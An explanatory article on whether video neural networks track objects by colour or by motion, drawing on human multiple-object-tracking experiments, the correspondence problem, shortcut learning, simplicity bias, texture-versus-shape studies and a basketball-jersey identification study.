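# Testing whether video models track objects by colour or by motion

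## What does it mean to track an object by colour or by motion?

Object tracking means following a particular thing through a video, such as one car in traffic or one player on a pitch. Many trackers are neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network can learn to track an object by colour, searching each new frame for something of the same colour, or by motion, joining the object's successive positions into a path. In ordinary video both methods usually identify the same object, so a good score there does not show which one the network uses.

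To test whether a model tracks by colour or by motion, researchers build videos in which following an object's colour can lead to a different answer than following its motion. A central example is FeatureTracker, which Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tracking Objects That Change in Appearance with Phase Synchrony*. In each short synthetic clip, one object, the target, starts inside a red square, and the viewer (a person or a network) has to decide whether it ends up in a blue one. Ten other objects, the distractors, also move around, and colours and shapes can change during the clip.

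### The correspondence problem

A video is a sequence of still frames, and nothing in a frame marks which object was the target in the previous one, so the viewer has to work this out again at every frame. Vision scientists call this the correspondence problem. Following Ullman, *Object correspondence in audition echoes vision* (Kriegeskorte, Rolke and Hein, 2025) defines it as the problem of linking the right appearances of an object across time and place.

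Dawson (1991) explains in *The How and Why of What Went Where in Apparent Motion* that N objects in one frame can be matched one-to-one with N objects in the next in N! ways, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. Two objects allow 2 matchings, three allow 6, and the eleven moving objects of a FeatureTracker clip allow 39,916,800 between one frame and the next. All of these matchings fit the measured positions, so a tracker needs a further assumption about how objects behave to pick out the right one.

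The simplest assumption is that objects move little between frames, so each object matches whatever is nearest to it in the next frame. Dawson gives a geometric reason to expect this, which is that an image leaves out movement in depth, so slow shifts across the image are much more common than fast ones.

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, give a condition under which matching each object to the nearest one in the next frame is unambiguous. The condition is 2d < Δ, where d is the furthest that any object moves between two frames and Δ is the smallest gap between any two objects. The target ends up at most d from its old position. A distractor starts at least Δ from that position and moves at most d closer, so it remains at least Δ − d away. The target is therefore nearer whenever d < Δ − d, which is the same condition. With gaps of 10 pixels and steps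 of up to 4, the target lands within 4 pixels of its old position and every distractor is at least 6 pixels from it. If the steps grow to 6, a distractor can land 4 pixels from that position while the target lands 6 away, and the nearest match is wrong. In Oxford University Press' *Motion Correspondence*, a demonstration for students, a ring of identical squares drifts across the screen in jumps, and matching each square to its nearest successor links some of them to the wrong neighbour.

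### Re-recognition and motion integration

There are two broad ways to track an object, by its colour or by its motion. *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (Linsley, Malik and colleagues, 2021) compares them, and Muzellec and colleagues also discuss both.

Re-recognition means tracking an object by finding the thing that looks like it in each new frame, however it got there. A red object among green ones is still easy to find after it passes behind a lorry or the camera drops half a second of video. A viewer who can re-recognise the target needs only the first and last frames. Liu and Lee make this point in computational terms. When objects look distinct, a machine can track the target with a visual search carried out all at once, instead of a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. The method fails when a distractor looks like the target, or when the target's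 appearance changes because a shadow falls on it or because it turns or changes shape.

Motion integration means tracking an object by joining its successive positions into one continuous path. The target's appearance does not matter, so it may change colour in every frame. Tracking is harder when the target jumps, since a long enough jump breaks the path, or when it crosses another object. Linsley and colleagues note that when two identical dots cross, they can briefly occupy the same place, and no viewer can tell them apart in that frame. The viewer has to extend the target's path through the overlap or remember its earlier course. Errors also last longer than they do under re-recognition, where a mistaken colour match in one frame can be corrected in the next. A viewer who switches to a distractor at a crossing will keep following it smoothly, and nothing in the motion will show the mistake.

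Psychologists have long argued over how much human vision relies on colour and how much on motion. Engineers tend to use both. According to *Simple Cues Lead to a Strong Multi-Object Tracker* (2022), the dominant design first detects the objects in each frame and then links the detections, often by appearance or by motion. An engineer can tell from the design of such a tracker which information links the detections, but can't tell this from the design of a network that has learned the whole task from examples.

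### Two dots that cross

A simple invented example shows the difficulty. Two dots, one red and one green, start at the left edge of the picture, one high and one low, and travel in straight lines to the right edge. In half of the videos their paths cross in the middle, and in the other half their paths are horizontal and never meet. A box in the first frame marks the target, which is red in some videos and green in others. The task is to say whether the target finishes high or low.

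Program A tracks by colour. It stores the colour inside the box, then finds that colour in the last frame. Program B tracks by motion, following the marked dot from frame to frame and continuing in the same direction where the dots overlap. In every training video, the dots keep their colours and move in straight lines, so both programs score 100 per cent despite using different rules, and would do the same on any number of similar videos.

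The crossing videos can be changed in two ways. In the swap version, the dots exchange colours when they overlap. Program A then picks the wrong dot every time, while Program B is as accurate as before. In the same-colour version, both dots are red throughout, so Program A can only guess. We can also add a Program C, which uses colour when the dots' colours differ and motion when they match.

| Program | Ordinary crossings | Colours swap at the crossing | Both dots the same colour |
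|---|---|---|---|
| A: colour | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| B: motion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C: colour first, motion as a fallback | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The swap version is ambiguous. A video of two dots that pass through each other and exchange colours is identical, pixel for pixel, to a video of two dots that bounce off each other and keep their colours. Program B's answer counts as right only because whoever built the video decided that a dot is the thing on the straight path. A viewer who took the dots for billiard balls would reasonably agree with Program A. The same-colour version has the same ambiguity, so anyone who builds such tests has to rule out the other reading. In PathTracker, the tracking test that Linsley and colleagues built from identical dots, every dot turns by less than 20 degrees from one frame to the next, which leaves little room for a bounce.

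### Equal scores in real networks

This field uses four main kinds of network. A 3D convolutional network slides small learned filters over the video, and each filter spans a patch of the image across a few neighbouring frames (three in the networks described in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* by Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2017). A video transformer cuts the video into patches and lets every patch draw information from the others. A recurrent network reads the frames in order and carries a memory from one to the next. A vision-language model, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Liu and Lee test on shell games, is a language model that also takes in images or video frames and answers in text. All four kinds receive colour and have some access to change over time, so knowing a network's design is not enough to tell whether it has learned to track by colour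 or by motion.

The score does not either, and the same problem arises with real videos. In action recognition, a network has to name what people in a video are doing. Tran and colleagues noted that a network working on single frames, which cannot register motion, came remarkably close to the best results of the time on a large benchmark of sports videos. They called this "both surprising and frustrating".

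Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, where they built several versions of a video transformer. One version let each patch draw only on patches in the same frame, while another let it draw on patches in every frame. On Kinetics-400, a standard collection of human action clips, the same-frame version scored 76.9 per cent and the every-frame version 77.4. On another collection, Something-Something V2, they scored 36.6 and 58.5 per cent. The Kinetics clips could be classified with hardly any information about the order of events, so the scores on them could not show which version was able to use that information.

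D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on. Across image recognition, medical imaging and language tasks, they found that models differing only in the random seed, the arbitrary number used to start training, could match on the ordinary test and still behave differently on tests designed to probe them, so the seed in effect determined which rule a model learned. The theory of shortcut learning addresses the separate question of why a network might favour colour over motion.

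### What counts as reliance

A cue is a property of the video, such as colour or motion, that a viewer can use to work out the right answer. In the ordinary crossings, both colour and motion are cues. A model relies on a cue if changing only that cue makes its answers worse. A test that changes colours and paths together cannot show which change made the answers worse.

A deliberate difference between the training and test videos is a distribution shift. Test videos are in-distribution if their statistics match those of the training videos, and out-of-distribution otherwise. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish tests that compare average accuracy before and after a shift from contrastive tests, which alter a single input and check whether the output changes as it should. The swapped dots can be used in either kind of test.

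Program C shows why a claim that a model relies on a cue must specify how the cue was changed. It fails completely when the colours are swapped but is unaffected when the colour difference is removed. Researchers working on still images have found the same discrepancy. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that setting two cues against each other reveals only which one a model prefers, and that measuring reliance requires suppressing a single cue and seeing how far accuracy falls. A standard image classifier kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 28 per cent when they scrambled local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, whereas a well-known earlier study using conflicting cues had found that they follow texture.

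Suppression has its own weakness. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that a fall in accuracy also depends on how much useful information the change destroyed. They compared blurring with distortion of shape at settings that did about equal damage by a common measure, and all five of the older-style networks they tested then came out as relying more on texture. (They also distorted shape by a different method from that of Burgert and colleagues, so this is not quite a rerun of the same experiment.)

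The same difficulty arises with video. Suppose a network's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent when objects have new colours, and from 90 to 75 per cent when their paths are less regular. By this definition, the network relies on both cues. It is harder to say whether it relies more on colour, because there is no obvious way to compare the size of a change in hue with the size of a bend in a path.

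### Where the difference matters in use

Lighting often changes an object's colour on camera without changing its path. When a car drives into the shade of a bridge, for example, a tracker that goes by colour may lose it or jump to another car.

Rows of identical parts cause the opposite problem. Identical bottles on a conveyor belt can't be told apart by colour, so a camera that counts them depends on motion, which is limited by Liu and Lee's condition. If the bottles stand 10 centimetres apart and the belt advances 6 centimetres per frame, the nearest match for each bottle is the one behind it, 4 centimetres back. A tracker that matches by distance alone would therefore show the belt moving backwards.

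People in uniform are an intermediate case. For *DanceTrack*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected 100 videos, mostly of group dancing, in which the dancers wear similar or identical clothes and often change places. They scored trackers out of 100 on a measure that combines how well they find people with how well they keep track of who is who. A tracker that predicts each dancer's next position from steady motion scored 47.8, and a version that also matched appearance scored slightly lower, at 45.8. Dancers don't move steadily, though, and a learned model of movement raised the score to 51.6.

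Appearance can still help in the dance videos. A tracker that makes fine comparisons of appearance, and was trained on these videos, scored 54.2 on the benchmark's test set, against 55.1 for the best of the motion-based trackers. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) goes further, arguing that irregular movement in these videos can make motion-based trackers fail, while appearance still works well. Dancers in matching outfits still differ in face, hair and build, and a network can learn to use these differences.

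## How do people track moving objects?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people track moving objects. They usually remove one source of information, such as differences in colour, and measure how well people track the objects without it.

Machine-learning papers often lump three things together as motion. Position is where an object is at a given moment. Motion direction is the way it is heading then. A smooth path is one on which earlier positions predict later ones, such as a straight line or a gentle curve. An object that changes direction at random several times a second doesn't have a smooth path, and its current direction is little help in predicting where it will be a second later. But its position changes only slightly from moment to moment, so a viewer can still follow it by position alone.

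### Following identical objects

The standard experiment is multiple object tracking, in which a person follows several objects among others that look the same. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten white crosses on a black screen. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten then moved for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds. At some point a white square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and the student had to press a key if that cross was a target. A trial ended if the student's eyes moved from the centre of the screen, so nobody could do the task by following a target with their gaze.

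Targets and distractors differed only in their history, so a student who lost a target could not recognise it again. Even with five targets, the students responded to 85.6 per cent of the flashes on a target. They missed more flashes and responded more slowly as the number of targets rose. With five targets, the best student missed 6 per cent of flashes and the worst missed 28 per cent.

The students might have got these scores without following all the targets at once. They could have attended to one target at a time, memorised its position before moving to the next, and on returning picked whichever object was nearest to that position. To rule this out, Pylyshyn and Storm ran a second experiment with 11 other students and a harder display. Four targets and four distractors moved at an average of about 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second (a degree is roughly the width of a little fingernail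 at arm's length). Every target always had another object within 1.5 degrees.

A round trip of the four targets covered 34 degrees on average. At the fastest shift of attention then recorded, 4 milliseconds per degree, the trip would take 136 milliseconds, during which an average object would travel about one degree. Twice that distance, about two degrees, exceeds the gap of 1.5 degrees or less, so Liu and Lee's condition for nearest matching already fails. When Pylyshyn and Storm simulated the scheme on the animations from their experiment, it scored less than 8 per cent, and assumptions that favoured it raised the prediction to about 40 per cent at most. The students correctly identified 87 per cent of the flashes on targets.

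Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that people have a small number of mental pointers that stick to objects as they move, whatever the objects look like. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) argued in *How many objects can you track* that the limit comes mainly from a resource that people can divide flexibly among targets. Holcombe (2023), in the review *Attending to Moving Objects*, also holds that the limit varies with the display, and adds that the left and right halves of the visual field each have their own limit. Four or five targets is therefore a fair summary of the early experiments, but the limit is not fixed.

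### Following an object that stays in one place

People can also follow an object when its position doesn't distinguish it from another. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, a review, cites an experiment in which two striped discs lay exactly on top of each other and looked like transparent layers. Each disc's tilt, stripe width and colour changed gradually and at random, with the colour ranging from grey to red. Four observers had to track the disc that had started with a clockwise tilt of 45 degrees, and after ten seconds they picked the right one 90 per cent of the time.

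The observers had to follow the target disc's appearance as it changed, much as they would follow an object through space. Psychologists call this tracking through feature space, meaning the range of possible colours, tilts and stripe widths. A rule such as "follow the redder disc" would have failed because the discs often passed each other in these features, and remembering how the target looked at the start would not have helped.

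A second experiment suggests that people can follow only one object at a time in this way, at least when the objects are in the same place. Small jumps interrupted the gradual changes, and observers had to report the direction of two of them. When both jumps belonged to the same disc, observers were right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83 per cent they scored when making one judgement at a time. When each disc had one jump, accuracy fell to 69 per cent, close to the 66 per cent expected of someone who could attend to only one disc.

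If a target turns slowly from red to green, a viewer who searches for red will lose it, but a viewer who compares each frame with the one before can still follow it by colour. A test video with a gradual colour change therefore doesn't force viewers to rely on motion.

### Does position alone decide which object is which?

According to one influential view, people track an object by its position even when it also has a distinctive look. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009), in *Object correspondence across brief occlusion*, trace this view to the theory of object files, which Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed in 1992. An object file is a temporary mental record of an object, attached to its position. The file may contain the object's colour and shape, but according to the theory people can't use these to find the right file. They have to locate the object by its position first.

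The main evidence comes from experiments with letters in boxes. Two boxes each show a letter briefly, the letters disappear, the boxes move, and a letter then appears in one of them. People usually respond faster if that box showed the same letter before. This suggests they have treated the box as the same object throughout.

In 2007, Mitroff and Alvarez tested whether a matching appearance could produce this effect without a continuous path. In one condition, two identical boxes moved visibly to new places. In the other, two objects that differed in colour, size and shape jumped to new places across a blank screen, so only their looks showed which was which. People responded faster to a letter in its original object after visible movement, but not after a jump. Mitroff and Alvarez concluded that similar looks are not enough to make people treat something as the same object.

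Hollingworth and Franconeri objected that a sudden jump is itself a reason to think an object is new, whereas the boxes that moved had no comparable break in their appearance. They also objected that people can remember letters by name, without connecting them to the look of the box. They therefore used unfamiliar shapes on coloured discs, had people repeat digits aloud to make the shapes hard to name, and moved the discs behind a screen before showing the shapes again. People had to say whether the two shapes were the same as before.

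When the discs had the same colour, people were 73 milliseconds faster if the shapes reappeared where the movement of their discs implied. When the movement left it unclear which disc was which, they were 32 milliseconds faster if each shape was still on a disc of its original colour. Colour made a difference of 52 milliseconds even when the positions were clear. In another experiment that varied both, a wrong position slowed people by 69 milliseconds and a wrong colour by 46, but the gap between these two effects could be due to chance.

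In their last experiment, Hollingworth and Franconeri had the discs jump without visible movement, much as Mitroff and Alvarez had, and still found a colour effect of 74 milliseconds. So their first objection doesn't explain the disagreement. They thought it more likely that their method was more sensitive. The method is also indirect, since it measures how quickly people recognise a shape without requiring them to say which disc was which. *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence* (2010) gives some further support, with evidence that abruptly changing an object's features can disrupt the advantage in the letter task even when the object's path is continuous.

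### Colour during continuous tracking

Colour may matter more than usual when an object is behind a screen, because its position can't be seen. In *The Role of Visual Working Memory in Attentive Tracking of Unique Objects*, Makovski and Jiang (2009) tested objects that stayed in view. People tracked more accurately when every object had its own colour, especially when distractors came close to the targets. This advantage disappeared when the objects changed colour one to four times a second, even though no two were ever the same colour at once. It also disappeared when people had to hold several other colours in memory.

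Makovski and Jiang concluded that people store the targets' colours in working memory, the short-term store for information in current use. A person who loses a target can search for its colour. This is re-recognition, used to recover from a mistake. A later study, *How Do Humans Perform in Multiple Object Tracking With Unstable Features*, found that changing features can still help when they change more slowly, about once every 1.5 seconds. One explanation it offers is that people need time to memorise each new appearance.

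Memory may not be the whole explanation. Eng and Trick (2025), in *The Effect of Feature Changes on Multiple Object Tracking*, had people follow four targets among 16 items, each a unique combination of colour and shape. People did better than with identical items even when no two targets shared a colour or a shape. This held when all the items took on new colours and shapes partway through, which would have made the colours people had memorised useless. Different colours may also help people tell a target from a neighbour as they pass, but this would not explain why Makovski and Jiang's changing colours didn't help.

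Targets that shared a colour or shape were even easier to follow in Eng and Trick's experiment. Accuracy stayed steady if the change kept such groups together, for example by turning every red item purple, but fell if the red items turned several different colours. People were evidently using colour to treat the targets as a group rather than to identify each one.

*Tracking by location and features*, by Papenmeier, Meyerhoff and colleagues, reports the experiments closest to the earlier example of swapped dots. People followed three of nine white balls as they rolled across a floor on a computer screen. Halfway through the six-second trial, the whole scene abruptly rotated by 30 degrees. The balls were coloured only from half a second before the rotation to half a second after it. In some trials all nine had the same colour. In others each had its own colour, and the balls either kept their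 colours or exchanged them when the scene rotated.

People tracked balls more accurately when the balls had distinct colours that stayed the same than when they were all one colour, and less accurately when the colours were swapped. Swaps reduced accuracy because people tended to mistake distractors for targets if they had colours that had belonged to targets. Three of the six distractors had such colours after a swap, and people wrongly chose 0.99 of these per trial on average, against 0.57 of the other three. The same bias appeared in a second experiment in which colour never helped and people were told to ignore it, so it was probably not a deliberate strategy.

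Papenmeier and colleagues then compared trials with and without the rotation in a single experiment. With the rotation, swapping the colours again reduced accuracy, and people chose more distractors in former target colours than other distractors (1.00 against 0.74 per trial). Without it, the swap had no clear effect, and people chose the two kinds of distractor almost equally often (0.28 and 0.25 per trial). The experiment had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a small effect of colour without the rotation, but the effect was significantly larger with the rotation.

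Their explanation is that people use both position and appearance, and give each more weight when it is more reliable. This makes people nearly the reverse of Program C, the invented program that tracks two crossing dots by colour and uses motion only when the colours match. Unlike Program C, though, people don't switch completely from one to the other. Hollingworth and Franconeri found that colour had an effect even when position was unambiguous, but only for objects that had passed out of sight.

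Holcombe's review concludes that people can select and update more objects by position than by features such as colour and shape. Recordings of brain activity also suggest this. A talk listed in *Attention*, a Vision Sciences Society conference programme, described an electrical brain signal that grew with the number of discs people were tracking. The signal did not change reliably with the number of colours on each disc, even when people had to remember all the colours.

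### Do people predict where an object will go?

A person who follows an object by position could look for it near where they last saw it. They could also extrapolate, using its direction and speed to predict where it will be next.

Extrapolation would have helped little in Pylyshyn and Storm's second experiment. The objects changed speed and direction every 100 to 150 milliseconds, and the direction an object was moving at one moment had a correlation of only 0.11 with the direction from there to its position about two thirds of a second later. When Pylyshyn and Storm let their simulated scheme extrapolate between visits to a target, it did only slightly better. People can evidently track well without smooth paths, but the experiment didn't test whether they use smooth paths when they have them.

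Other researchers tested whether people extrapolate the objects' movement by making all the objects vanish briefly. In one experiment, the objects stayed invisible for 100 to 500 milliseconds and reappeared where their movement would have taken them. Accuracy fell as the gap grew longer, and control experiments showed that the change in position was responsible, not the time that had passed. In a similar experiment, the objects vanished for up to 900 milliseconds and reappeared exactly where they had disappeared, and accuracy did not fall. If people had been extrapolating, they should have done better in the first experiment.

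People also seem to attend to the space ahead of a moving object. In another experiment, objects approached a wall and either bounced off it or passed through. Just before the objects reached the wall, a small probe could appear on either possible path. People detected the probe better on the straight path, whether they were tracking one object or several, and even when the objects normally bounced. They anticipated a bounce only when they had little else to track. However, detecting a probe ahead of an object does not show that people use the predicted position to decide which object is the target.

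Howe and Holcombe (2012) take an intermediate position in *Motion information is sometimes used as an aid to the visual tracking of objects*. *Tracking objects that move where they are headed* helps to show when motion information might be useful. People tracked triangles, some of which pointed in the direction they were moving. Pointing that way gave no advantage in ordinary tracking, but it helped people find their targets again after the display briefly went blank.

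People may also use motion when objects cross paths. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* describes a computer model that tracked objects from their momentary positions alone. It matched human performance in a task where objects always stayed at least 4 degrees apart. In a task where objects could cross paths, people reached the same accuracy as the model at about twice the speed, even with a single target. The researchers concluded that the model needed more information and turned to the objects' velocities (their speed and direction). Making paths less regular should therefore impair a viewer's tracking most in videos where objects meet or cross.

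## Why would a network learn colour when motion would also work?

People track objects mainly by position, and use colour chiefly to recover a target they have lost. A neural network starts without this tendency, and training gradually changes its internal settings to reduce its errors on the training videos. When matching colours and linking positions between frames would both remove the errors, the rule the network learns depends partly on chance, but networks also learn to use some cues over others fairly consistently. Most of the evidence for this comes from still images, where the competing cues are properties such as shape, texture and colour.

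### Rules that the training data cannot separate

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might follow into four nested sets. The first contains every possible rule. The second contains the rules that give right answers on the training images, if only by memorising them. The third contains the rules that also work on new images with the same statistics, and the fourth contains those that keep working when the statistics change, as the designers' intended rule should. A shortcut is in the third set but not the fourth, so it fails when the statistics change. Program A, the invented program that follows two crossing dots by colour, is a shortcut if the designers wanted it to follow the path.

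One published example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network could use shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on the training pictures and on any new pictures made in the same way. A simple three-layer network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once position was no longer linked to shape.

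A convolutional network, which slides the same filters over the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut, so a network's design affects which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues list three other influences: the training data, the procedure that adjusts the network's settings, and the measure of error that training reduces. They note that the usual measure for classification makes networks more likely to stop learning once they have found a simple rule that works. In tracking, a network that has learned to match colours would make few errors on the training videos, so further training would do little to make it use motion.

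### Shape against texture

The best-known preference of this kind is for texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured it with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. For example, an algorithm repainted a photograph of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images and had people and networks classify them into 16 categories. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

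When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent for three other networks.

The researchers then trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. This network classified images by shape 81 per cent of the time. The same design could therefore learn either cue, but had not needed to learn shape to classify ordinary photographs. A further test suggests that small patches are often enough to classify them. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its first five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on the repainted ones, the figure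 was only 10.0 per cent.

The figures for people and networks are less comparable than they look. Burgert and colleagues, whose suppression tests pointed to local shape instead of texture, also criticised the original experiment's design. The borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, giving networks more texture to use. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) has since supported the first criticism, reporting that removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did.

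The score can also mislead because it is a ratio, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out. Suppose one network names the shape in 40 per cent of images and the texture in another 40 per cent, while a second network names each in only 5 per cent. Both get a shape score of 50 per cent, although the second rarely recognises either.

Recent networks differ in whether they favour texture or shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image networks still mostly follow texture, but that guidance from language during training moves them towards shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), traditional convolutional networks lean towards texture, while generative models, which learn what realistic images look like, lean towards shape. Training methods also affect the results of suppression tests. When Burgert and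 colleagues scrambled local shape, a ResNet-50 with basic training lost most of its accuracy, while one with modern training kept 62 per cent and people kept 76 per cent.

Vision-language models also differ from people on other cues. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) includes a test in which an image's coarse structure conflicts with its fine detail. People followed the coarse structure 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.1 per cent for Google's Gemma-4-12B and 60.4 per cent for InternVL3.5-8B. The models did not all lean the opposite way from people in any of the paper's cue conflicts, so current models vary in their preferences rather than sharing one fault.

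### Simple cues

One explanation of these preferences is that training favours whichever cue gives the simplest rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. If every example of one class has a value above zero and every example of the other has a value below it, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the scale, separating them takes six cuts.

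In a test of this idea on images, each image had two pictures, one above the other. The first class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and the second had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Either half alone was enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. A network trained to tell cars from trucks in the same photographs without the digits reached 95.4 per cent accuracy. But when the digits were present, all four network designs tested relied on them completely. Swapping the photographs at random between images had no effect on the networks' answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

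The preference for simple cues persisted even when it made the networks less accurate. In an experiment with lists of numbers, the simple cue could give the right answer at most 95 per cent of the time, while any one of several complex cues could give it every time. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95 per cent. When that cue was removed, networks of the same designs learned the complex cues and scored 100 per cent.

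These artificial tasks are designed to make one cue much simpler than the others. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the use of such tasks to the lack of a general definition of a feature, the machine-learning term for what a network extracts from its input. Their own definition covers only networks with a single hidden layer. For real video, there is no simple way to count the cuts that colour and motion require.

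### Predictivity and availability

A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Experiments show that both affect which cue a network prefers, so it may prefer a less reliable cue that is easier to extract.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this with images of simple shapes in various textures and colours. Before training, a simple readout of a network's internal activity could already identify colour perfectly. Shape was harder to read, and texture harder still. After training on images in which either colour or shape was enough to give the answer, the readout could identify colour almost perfectly but shape much less well. In parts of one network, shape was even harder to read than before training.

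A readout shows what information a network carries, which may differ from what it uses. To test use, Hermann and Lampinen ran another experiment in which they made one cue uninformative and measured how well the network did with the other. The inputs were lists of zeros and ones. The easy cue could be computed with a weighted sum, while the hard cue depended on how values combined. The hard cue was right 90 per cent of the time. When the easy cue was close to chance, the network relied on the hard one, but by the time the easy cue was right 80 per cent of the time, the network relied more on the easy one, even though it was still less reliable.

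*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied the two properties separately. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and each object's colour gave a clue to the answer. When both clues were right 90 per cent of the time, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) favoured whichever object was bigger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle even if its colour was the less reliable clue.

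They also derived a formula for a simplified network with two layers. Suppose a cue has an average value of μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Its predictivity is then ρ = Φ(μ), where Φ(μ) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below μ. If a is the factor by which the cue is scaled up in the input, which stands for its availability, the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

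a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network therefore prefers the less reliable cue once that cue's scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's (1.28/1.04). The formula rests on several approximations, and it gives which cue the network prefers but not how strongly. In the same analysis, a purely linear network has no preference for the more available cue. In the accompanying experiments, networks with more layers had a stronger preference for it.

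### Why colour should be easier than motion

The first layer of a network can detect colour from a single frame, but motion can only be detected by comparing frames. Suppose a dot is on the left or the right in each of two frames, with all four combinations equally common, and a network has to determine whether it moved. The dot's position in either frame alone doesn't help, so the network has to combine the two. The hard cue in Hermann and Lampinen's lists poses the same kind of problem, which suggests that a network will tend to learn colour first.

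This argument needs some caution. The filters in a 3D convolutional network cover a few neighbouring frames, so its first layer can detect a short movement as well as a colour. It can't detect the whole path, which the network has to assemble from many such movements. But to track by colour, the network also has to store the target's colour at the start and compare it with what it finds later. If colours change during the clip, as they can in FeatureTracker, it may have to update the stored colour many times. Colour should therefore have the greatest advantage when objects keep their colours and the clips are long.

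What a network learns also depends on how reliably each cue identifies the target. If several distractors share the target's colour in most training videos, colour will often give the wrong answer, and a network has more to gain from learning motion. None of the experiments described so far involved tracking, so they give a reason to expect a tracking network to learn colour but don't show that it does.

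### Basketball players in new jerseys

In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used real video to test whether networks recognise people by how they move. They collected 4,583 clips, averaging 1.71 seconds, of free throws by 120 professional basketball players. Every player performs the same action, so the action itself doesn't reveal who is performing it. They removed the background and made three versions of each clip: one with the player's full appearance, one with only a silhouette and one with only a moving skeleton. They then trained separate copies of three video networks on each version to identify the player.

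In the ordinary test, the researchers divided each player's clips at random between training and testing. In a second test, they divided the clips by jersey, so that each player wore a different jersey in the test clips than in the training clips. The table gives the percentage of clips in which a network identified the right player. Random guessing would be right 0.8% of the time.

| Network | Full appearance, ordinary test | Silhouette, ordinary test | Full appearance, new jerseys | Silhouette, new jerseys |
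|---|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 5.3 | 89.1 |
| VideoMAEV2 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| UniFormerV2 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 22.9 | 88.8 |

The full-appearance clips contained all the movement in the silhouettes, plus the players' faces. Yet the networks trained on them did far worse when the jerseys changed, so by the definition of reliance used here, they relied heavily on the jersey. The ordinary test didn't reveal this reliance, and these networks even scored slightly higher on it than the networks trained on silhouettes.

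The collapse doesn't prove that these networks had learned nothing about movement. A player's new jersey may look like one that a teammate wore in the training clips, which would make it misleading rather than just unhelpful. Program C, which falls back on motion, would also fail such a test.

It is also uncertain how much of the silhouette networks' success is due to motion. A silhouette shows a player's build and posture, and a network for still images identified the player from the first silhouette alone 77.2 per cent of the time. Lei and colleagues blurred the outlines to test whether the video networks depended on body shape. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, so fine details of the outline mattered little, but blurring leaves the general build and posture visible.

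Shuffling the frames is a better test of motion, because it keeps every posture but destroys the order. Lei and colleagues trained and tested two of the networks on shuffled clips. With silhouettes, VideoMAEV2 fell from 95.5 to 43.8 per cent, and UniFormerV2 from 95.7 to 80.8. With full appearance, the same networks lost only 1.1 and 3.6 points, so the order of the frames was nearly dispensable when appearance was available. Without appearance, how much the order mattered depended on the network, and UniFormerV2 could still identify most players from shuffled silhouettes.

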